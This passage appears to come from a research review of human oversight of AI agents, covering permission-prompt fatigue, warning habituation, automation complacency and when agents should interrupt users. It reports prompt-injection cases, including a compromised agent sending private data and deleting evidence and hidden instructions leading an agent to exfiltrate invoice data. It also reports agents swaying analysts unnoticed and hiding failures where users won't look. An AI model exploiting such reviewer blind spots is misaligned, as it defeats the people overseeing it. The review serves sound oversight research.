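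Wauters's game shows how a familiar command can hide an attack. Players approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time, making it the most frequently missed threat. The agent's history log, just above the prompt, showed that the underlying script would send data to an outside server. Across three commands of this type, players missed the attack 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent out data or ran malicious code. They missed obviously destructive commands only 11.7% of the time. Information about a command's effects evidently has to be more prominent than a line in a log, at least when people are in a hurry. (Better prompt designs, and the much higher refusal rate for whole plans, belong to the later discussion of when an assistant should interrupt.)

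### Noticing a compromised agent

An attacker can also make an agent deceive its user. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice. They gave 303 people three tasks each from a set of nine, which included choosing a job candidate and writing a medical report. The researchers had compromised all the agents. In the email task, for example, a malicious message made the agent send private information and then delete the evidence.

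Participants saw one of three warnings: a notice at the start of the experiment, a reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output. After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By this generous measure, 8.6% noticed with the initial notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Only 2.7% of participants correctly described an attack.

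The alert appeared at the right moment and stopped people's work until they acknowledged it, yet three-quarters of those who received it reported nothing unusual. It is less clear how much better the alert worked than the reminder, because the paper's methods describe three groups of about 100 people, while its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the group sizes in the results are correct, the difference between the reminder and the alert is about three people.

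Professionals with advanced technical expertise noticed the attacks slightly less often than other participants under all three warnings. With the initial notice, the rates were 6.8% for the experts and 9.6% for the others. Li and colleagues think that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's output and take its working process for granted. The differences are too small to show that expertise makes people more vulnerable, but it didn't protect them much. This result and that of Dissanayake and colleagues can both be true, because Dissanayake's programmers were looking for faults in code, where their training was directly useful, whereas Li and colleagues hid the attacks in places such as résumés, emails and descriptions of the agent's tools.

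People may not learn from such attacks if they don't notice them. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), participants watched agents carry out tasks that contained privacy and security attacks. The agents often failed to defend themselves, but for all six types of attack, participants were about as willing to delegate the tasks afterwards as before. The researchers suggest that participants may not have recognized the attacks.

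An agent that nobody has compromised can also influence experts without their noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

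Both options were defensible, so the analysts had not missed a dangerous action. But the agent could influence their decisions by arguing honestly for one option, and such an argument would not normally trigger a permission prompt.

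## What does research on security warnings say about repeated prompts?

People stop looking closely at a warning after seeing it a few times, but most still obey browser warnings about dangerous websites. Security researchers found this years before anyone had to supervise an AI agent, in studies that included one of 25 million warnings. Their work suggests that a prompt's success depends heavily on how often it appears and how often it is right. Permission prompts for AI agents appear too often and raise too many false alarms.

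### How attention to a warning fades

Habituation to repeated warnings is largely automatic. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), a person who first sees a warning forms a mental model of it, and the brain unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. If they look alike, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the screen. Attention partly recovers when the warning looks different or when warnings stop for a while and the model fades.

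Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) measured habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply as people saw the same images again, and it fell more for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software. The researchers concluded that habituation follows from how the brain works and doesn't show that users are lazy or careless. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reported a large drop in activity by the second viewing.

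Earlier studies had covered only single sessions, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with images of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. The average number of fixations (points where the eyes came to rest) fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. A night without warnings restored some of the lost attention, but not enough to stop the decline.

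Half of the warnings changed their appearance from one showing to the next, with an added symbol, a red background, or a jiggling or zooming animation. People still habituated to these warnings, but the eye-tracking estimates imply that their attention declined about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly across the week than it did for warnings that stayed the same.

Participants in the scanner looked at 260 images a day, which is unlike ordinary computer use, and never had to decide whether to obey a warning. The researchers therefore added a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their mobile devices. These people saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, but still obeyed them substantially less by the end. When the warnings changed in appearance, obedience fell much more slowly and was still high after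 three weeks.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested something closer to an agent's permission prompts, in experiments that Vance and colleagues summarize. They showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

An agent's prompts also show new text in a familiar box, and the new text is the important part. Changing the box's appearance might regain some of the user's attention, but if every prompt jiggles, the user can't tell from the movement which command is dangerous.

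### Browser warnings that most people obeyed

The best evidence that warnings can work comes from Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*. They analysed 25,405,944 warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed in the spring and early summer of 2013 to users who had agreed to share data. Each warning discouraged the user from continuing but allowed it. The table shows how often people continued.

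| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may trick users into giving up passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people were more likely to obey the more accurate warnings. The malware and phishing warnings relied on a Google list that was almost always right. A certificate error can mean an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set something up incorrectly.

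Many more people ignored the certificate warning in Chrome than in Firefox, and accuracy doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. For the same behavior, Firefox would record one decision to continue out of two warnings (50%), and Chrome nine out of ten (90%). Repeated prompts can therefore raise an approval rate without anyone becoming less careful, which makes Claude Code's 97% even harder to interpret.

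Extra clicks did not seem to deter people from bypassing browser warnings. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to bypass, and 84% of users who made the first two also made the third. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet users bypassed Chrome's more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision and then click as many times as necessary. Hardly anyone sought more information. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details".

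Users also showed signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome, an untrusted issuer, accounted for 56% of certificate warnings. Users continued past these warnings more often than past those for expired certificates (82% versus 57%), and more quickly. This is consistent with habituation, but users may instead find an expired certificate more surprising, because it often appears on a site that used to work.

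Technical skill gave no obvious protection. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt assumed to be more technical on average, ignored Firefox's phishing warning 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux does not make phishing less dangerous.

In earlier laboratory studies, participants ignored warnings much more often, partly because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task. In a bank-login study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants ignored a certificate warning, but only 36% of those who logged in with their own passwords did. Anthropic's testers may have been careless for the same reasons.

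Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, using visual cues to promote the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Google could promote the safe choice because it knew which one that was, but the designer of a permission prompt usually doesn't know whether the user should press "allow".

### Screens that people accept without reading

Phone permission screens are more like an agent's prompts than browser warnings are, because they appear for both good and bad software. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied these screens when Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation and users could accept them all or cancel.

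In a survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. To avoid relying on self-reports, the researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app, then asked them to describe the page they had just left. Four had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew about them, and ten didn't know the page listed any. Three of those who knew but hadn't looked said they used to look and had stopped. About 90% of apps showed a permissions list, and one woman had gradually lost her concern about location access because so many of her apps requested it.

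Most people would not have fully understood the list even if they had read it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Many seemed to rely on the large category headings. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and while 35% knew that it allowed calls, 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card. The screens did help a minority, since a fifth of the people in the laboratory study could give details of a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the app's permissions.

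Familiar-looking dialogs can also encourage people to agree without thinking. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it, even though they had sought out a privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a voluntary choice made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell think people had grown used to dialogs that left them no real choice.

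Defaults also affect what people agree to. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. When visitors had to opt in to each use of their data, fewer than 0.1% agreed to all of them. But visitors can often ignore a cookie notice and carry on reading, whereas an agent that asks permission stops work until the user answers, and "allow" is the easiest way to restart it.

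### When ignoring a prompt is reasonable

Some people may ignore security advice because following it takes more effort than it saves. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that advice is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is smaller than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so even advice that prevented every attack would be worthwhile only if it took less than one second a day.

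Herley applied this to the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimated that 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss across all users was 2.22 minutes a year. A user who spent one minute a day checking addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, or 164 times the average loss. If checking only halved the risk, it would have to take less than 0.18 seconds a day to save time overall. Banks also reimbursed most stolen money, so users had even less to gain from checking.

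The same calculation works for an agent's permission prompts. In a study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer a conventional approval prompt and refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Imagine a developer who answers 40 such prompts a day with the same care:

1. She spends about 11 minutes a day on them, or 40 hours over 220 working days.
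2. If a harmful action takes ten hours to repair, refusing 45% of them saves an average of 4.5 hours per harmful request.
3. The prompts repay her time if the agent makes at least nine harmful requests a year, or about one in every 1,000 prompts.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much damage an action can do and how often she would catch it. The table also shows the result at the 13.6% refusal rate of Anthropic's testers.

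| Loss from one harmful action | She refuses 45% | She refuses 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 in 1,000 prompts | 1 in 300 prompts |
| 200 hours | 1 in 20,000 prompts | 1 in 6,000 prompts |

Prompts about actions that are easy to undo will rarely be worth answering carefully, but a prompt before the agent erases a year's work could be, even if the danger is very rare. If 36 of her 40 daily prompts concern actions that can't do lasting harm, dropping those would save 90% of the time and lose little protection. The calculation leaves out the time she needs to get back to what she was doing, which would make the prompts look worse. It also counts only her own time, and a deleted customer database would mostly harm other people.

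Herley's argument is weaker as an explanation of why people ignore prompts. He interprets their behaviour as a judgement that the advice isn't worth the effort, but habituated people would ignore worthwhile advice too. He also acknowledges that nobody knew how often most of the attacks succeeded, so neither he nor the users could confidently judge whether the advice was worth following. His case was strongest for certificate errors, where he found no evidence that a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. By contrast, the malware warnings that Akhawe and Felt studied were almost always right, and most people obeyed them.

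### The compliance budget

Individually reasonable prompts can add up to more than people will tolerate. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees' decisions depended on the burdens and personal benefits of compliance, both actual and expected. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold, beyond which compliance falls, so an organization should use this limited willingness to comply where it matters most.

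Seventeen interviews can't show where the threshold lies or how sharply compliance falls beyond it. But the idea explains how a harmless-looking prompt can make a system less safe. An agent that asks for permission to list the files in a folder uses up some of the patience its user will need when it asks to delete them. An employee with a deadline may also gain little from refusing a risky command if the company would bear the loss.

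Habituation and a limited compliance budget need partly different remedies. Changing a prompt's appearance may regain the attention of someone who has stopped noticing it, but it will only annoy someone who has read it and decided that complying isn't worth the trouble. Removing unnecessary prompts helps in both cases.

### Login requests and number matching

Login approval requests show that a little extra effort can fix a failing prompt. Many employers require employees to approve or deny each login on their phone, in addition to entering a password. A thief who has the password can trigger requests repeatedly until the employee approves one by mistake or to make them stop. In September 2022, Uber disclosed that an attacker had got in this way after a contractor eventually accepted a request.

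Number matching makes it much harder for a user to approve a thief's login with a careless tap. The login screen displays a number, and the user has to type it into the phone. Someone who is really logging in can see the number and loses only a few seconds. When a thief starts the login, the number appears on the thief's screen, so the user doesn't know what to type. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for Authenticator approval notifications in May 2023.

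Extra clicks in browser warnings did little because people who had already decided to continue could click through without learning anything. Number matching requires employees to enter a number that they have only when the login is their own, so it protects even those who aren't thinking about security. It can still fail if a thief phones the employee, pretends to be technical support and reads out the number.

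There is no equally simple test for an agent's prompts, because harmful and harmless requests come from the same agent in the same session. The nearest equivalent is to make users type the name of what they are about to delete, as GitHub does before it deletes a code repository. Typing the name could help a user notice that the agent has picked the wrong folder, but it would not alert them if the right folder contains something they need.

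### What carries over to agents

The findings about repetition probably apply to agents, since they concern human attention and not a particular kind of software. If people came to obey warnings less often when they saw fewer than five a day, the practitioner who had to click something every ten seconds had little chance of staying alert. Agents' users will probably also rarely open a link for more details, and extra "are you sure?" clicks will probably achieve little.

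The high success rates of browser warnings are less likely to apply to agents' permission prompts. A malware warning appears because Google has evidence that a particular site is dangerous. A permission prompt usually appears because an action belongs to a category that might be dangerous, even though nearly all the actions in that category are harmless. Most people also lose little by leaving a suspicious website, whereas refusing an agent's request can stop the job they wanted done. The browser results therefore support rare, specific alerts more than they support asking about every action.

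Agents' requests are also more varied than browser warnings. Variety might slow habituation a little, but it makes past experience a less reliable guide to new requests. In a study of certificate warnings by Sunshine and colleagues, people remembered their responses to earlier warnings and repeated them, even when the risk had changed. Someone who has approved twenty harmless shell commands could easily approve the next one too, even if it is riskier.

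In the laboratory study by Felt and colleagues, six of the 25 Android users had learned about permissions from app reviews, so a careful minority could protect others who installed the same app. But an AI agent's request often concerns one user's files at one point in a task, so nobody else will have reviewed it.

Even a careful reader may not be able to judge a request from the prompt alone. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and it then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. To refuse, the user would have to know how the agent had made the file several steps earlier, and a conventional prompt doesn't show that. (How to design approval screens that do is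 a matter for the later discussion of when an assistant should interrupt.)

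## What does research on automation say about people who supervise machines?

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, and over time they lose some of the skill they would need to take over. Psychologists and engineers described this in cockpits and control rooms long before anyone used an AI agent. Their findings complicate the advice, from research on warnings, to prompt users less often. A user who gets fewer prompts may read each one more carefully, but she is also less involved in the work and may understand it less when something goes wrong.

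### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they regard human operators as unreliable, then leave the operators with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine is hard for someone who has only been watching it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas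 someone who takes over from a failing machine may have to act at once.

Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Companies often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then ask a person to check them. The operator can't follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

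Bainbridge expected the problem to grow, because the supervisors of her day had learned the work by doing it by hand and later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen with coding agents, since many programmers who supervise them learned to program without them.

Her paper is short and relies on examples and other people's studies, so it can't show how large these effects are. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review based on case studies, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

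### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency and automation bias are different but overlapping failures. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), complacency occurs when people's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias occurs when people making a decision with an imperfect aid follow its wrong advice or overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it.

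Suppose an agent is tidying a user's mailbox while she writes a report. She is complacent if she never checks what it is deleting. She shows automation bias if she sees that it has labelled a letter from the tax office as promotional and deletes the letter anyway. Both failures can also happen with a permission prompt, because a busy user may click "allow" without reading the request, or read it and assume that the agent has a good reason for it.

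Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. A notice telling users to check the agent's work carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on complacency. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

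After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Some of the constant systems had low reliability, so people can apparently come to trust even a mediocre machine if it behaves consistently. But when participants had nothing to do except monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

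Both results are discouraging for the supervision of agents, because developers want an agent to perform consistently and users want to do something else while it works. Some users also run several agents at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it warns about.

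The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground in June 1995 after a similar lapse. The cable to its GPS antenna came loose within about an hour of the ship leaving Bermuda for Boston. The receiver gave a brief alarm and began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without allowing for wind and current. The autopilot steered by these estimates for about 34 hours. The officers regularly plotted the ship's position, but they took it from the same GPS unit and didn't compare it with an independent navigation system on board. The ship struck a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course.

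Nobody was hurt. US investigators blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, along with inadequate training and poor equipment design. The plotting had kept the officers busy without giving them an independent check. A user who reviews an agent's work by reading the agent's own summary also lacks an independent check.

### Why people miss rare dangers

People also miss dangerous requests because such requests are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool, much as airport screeners search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. In later experiments, many misses in simple searches were hasty keypresses that people could correct when given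 the chance, but rare targets remained hard to find in more realistic images of luggage.

This fits the results for permission prompts. Wauters's players saw many threats and caught most of them, while Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command and usually approved it. The game's players also blocked many safe commands, as one would expect if frequent threats make people need less evidence before blocking a command. But the studies differed in other ways, and a proper test would change only the share of dangerous commands.

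Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when mental workload falls. If so, a supervisor with little to do would have less attention available for a sudden problem.

Research on driving gives this idea mixed support. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* found that drivers who did other things were less aware of the situation with automation than when driving manually. Highly automated cars gave drivers more opportunity to do other things than adaptive cruise control, which still required them to watch the road. But Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that earlier studies disagreed about whether partial automation lowers mental workload.

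### How much should the machine do?

A machine can gather information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out. The more of this it does, the higher its degree of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a higher degree of automation improves results while the automation works but worsens them when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

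Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's performance. A correlation of 1 means performance always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell. The table gives the average correlations.

| | All experiments | Experiments that moved from information to action |
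|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |

The right-hand column covers six experiments that compared a machine that only supplied or analysed information with one that recommended or carried out an action. The much stronger correlation after a failure suggests that people cope badly with the failure when a machine has been choosing for them. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the correlation of −0.90 is weak evidence for a sharp boundary between the two kinds of machine. Most of the 18 experiments also used students and fairly simple tasks.

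Professionals may do better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full power plant simulator. More automation made the crews more aware of the situation and had no measurable effect on their workload or how well they handled a failure.

In reply, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the automated system that helped the crews run their procedures kept working. More automation would therefore not be expected to do harm. They also noted that the study had few crews, and that the crews' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop with more automation. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation, but they don't show that the lumberjack effect occurs among professionals, which Wickens and colleagues accept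 is still an open question.

The main worry with an AI agent is that the agent itself will fail, which the nuclear study did not test. Someone who approves an agent's actions one by one is also already on the risky side of the boundary, if there is one, because the agent chooses each action and the person only accepts or refuses it. Removing the approval prompt takes away the person's chance to refuse, but the agent chooses the action either way.

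### Does overseeing agents erode the skills it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. To supervise an agent well, a person has to know the subject, stay alert and keep track of what the agent is doing. People maintain these abilities largely by doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that because the agent now does that work, people become worse at supervising over time.

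Some of the most direct evidence that experts lose skills comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop.

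Beginners may never acquire the skills. In an experiment published by Anthropic in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor of a coding agent needs most.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is less convincing, because a brain that works less hard on an easier task hasn't necessarily lost any ability.

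None of these studies tested whether months of supervising agents make people worse at catching the agents' mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, finding that frequent users of AI agents were not measurably better at checking the agents' code. Supervising agents may therefore do little to improve people's ability to check their work, but the study doesn't show that it makes them worse at it.

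Training could make the problem worse. Developers train models partly on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A tired user might approve a vague plan because it sounds fluent, when an alert user would reject it. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next user then finds the work harder to review and gives less reliable feedback.

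This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what users won't inspect could confine its failures to those areas. They present the feedback loop as a possibility and give no example of a deployed agent that developed this way. The loop also depends on developers treating approvals as a measure of quality, which they could stop doing.

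Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people might adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they unfold, and that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that practice doesn't cure complacency is arguably a stronger reply, but people could still adapt in other ways, for example by learning which actions need checking.

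According to Mitchell and colleagues, better explanations and activity logs would help, but only if people have the attention and knowledge to use them. Explanations can also be wrong, or can make people trust an agent more than they should. Better screen design cannot make an exhausted reviewer alert or give an unqualified one expertise, so employers would also have to change how they organize and train people.

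The most ambitious objection is that aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that such systems don't exist yet, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also doubt that training on human preferences will produce them, because people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these discourage scrutiny. That is a reasonable answer for today's models. It has less force against a more modest proposal, in which people remain responsible but other models do most of the checking. (The later discussion of automated reviewers takes this up.)

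### How experienced users supervise an agent

Real users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. According to The Decoder, the share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

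Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. It argues that people can oversee well without approving everything, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

The figures are consistent with that view, but they don't show that experienced users supervise as well as new ones. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Part of the increase in interruptions may just reflect a change in how people stop the agent.

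Experienced users may also interrupt more often per turn because each of their turns contains more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about 12 for an expert. "Expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task, not someone who has used Claude Code for a long time. But if experienced users are similar to these experts, and new users to the novices, interruptions would have fallen with experience from one in every 100 actions to one in about 130.

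Many of the interruptions also had little to do with danger. According to Anthropic's list of common reasons, reproduced by The Decoder, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic did not report how many harmful actions users stopped or failed to stop.

Anthropic's internal figures cover only one half of the lumberjack effect, the improvement in routine results that the meta-analysis would predict. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The figures don't show whether employees became slower to notice or repair the remaining failures.

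Few users at that time had to watch for longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit in one stretch, because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and only one in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 45 minutes. That may have changed, since Anthropic now promotes automatic review as a way to leave newer models running for hours on large tasks.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help when an agent gets into difficulty. Anthropic's study of expertise covered about 400,000 sessions. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still achieved a success verifiable from the transcript, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of cases, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

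These comparisons accounted for the type and value of the work. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Users may therefore have looked more expert because their sessions went well. The study can't show whether using agents erodes this expertise, though it suggests that users who lost it would succeed less often.

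### Fewer prompts or more involvement?

Research on warnings supports using fewer prompts, because people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. Research on automation finds that people with less to do detect fewer failures and recover from them less well. That would be a reason to keep prompts if answering them kept users involved in the work, but most routine approvals probably don't. A user can click "allow" forty times a day without choosing anything or learning what the agent is doing, much like someone copying down readings from a dial. Neither body of research therefore supports frequent approvals of low-risk actions.

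The effect of showing fewer prompts depends on which ones the developer removes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them dangerous. If the software prompts the user about all of them, 0.2% of the prompts are dangerous. If it can narrow them down to 20 that include both dangerous ones, the user sees less repetition and the share rises to 10%. If it instead picked 20 at random, the prompts would still be less tiring, but the share would stay at 0.2% on average, and most batches would contain neither dangerous request.

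However, if the software that selects requests wrongly treats a dangerous one as safe, the user never gets the chance to refuse it. A higher share of bad requests among those users see also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, the model's review raised the share of overreach among the prompts from 39% to 70%, yet people blocked slightly less of the overreach. Overreach was already so common before the review that rarity can't have been the main difficulty.

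The two lines of research do conflict over what the user knows between prompts. Someone who sees 20 requests out of 1,000 hasn't followed the other 980. As in the earlier case of report.csv, she may read a request carefully and still not know how the agent made the file. Bainbridge's operators needed up to half an hour to build up such knowledge, and a good prompt at the right moment can't replace all of it. She might have gained it by reading the other 980 requests properly, but not by just clicking through them.

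People can stay involved by making real choices instead of approving the agent's. In Anthropic's study of expertise, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the meta-analysis is right about the harm of letting a machine choose, offering these choices does more to keep a user capable than asking for approval to run another command. Answering them also takes time, and a user who decides only what the agent should do will still get little practice at spotting errors in how it does it.

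## How often, and about what, should an assistant interrupt?

An assistant should interrupt rarely, and mainly about consequences that the user can't undo or didn't ask for. The case for asking less often rests partly on a model of fatigue that nobody has yet fitted to data from real people. When the assistant does ask, it should probably explain what the action would do. In one small experiment, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests when they saw such an explanation as when they saw only a short description.

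### How extra prompts can make an agent less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a person who reviews an agent's actions and gradually tires. The reviewer's reliability is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and for the nth review it is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, meaning the number of requests the person can review before tiring. Each review beyond that lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25:

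- Review 13 is within capacity, so reliability is 1.0.
- Review 45 is 20 over capacity, so reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6.
- Review 65 is 40 over capacity, so reliability is 0.2, and it stays there.

Suppose a dangerous request is number 65 in a reviewer's queue. If the software had approved 20 of the earlier, harmless requests automatically, the dangerous one would have been number 45, and the reviewer would have been three times as likely to catch it.

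Turan applied the model to 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which he had labelled as dangerous or needing approval. A guard program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because the guard scored it too low or because the tired reviewer approved it.

| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
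|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions has an average reliability of 48%. If the reviewer sees only 80 of them (64%), average reliability rises to nearly 65%. The guard lets a few dangerous actions through in the second case, but the less tired reviewer's higher reliability more than offsets these misses. If the guard escalated even fewer actions, its mistakes would start to outweigh the gain in reliability.

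This result depends on how the guard selects actions for review as well as on reviewer fatigue. If the guard selected them at random, escalating everything would be safest, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, while nobody catches those that aren't reviewed.

Turan acknowledges that he assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. He also assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. His reviewer never recovers from fatigue, though real people take breaks. Two-thirds of the actions in his study were dangerous, so the safest share to escalate in ordinary work is probably far below 64%.

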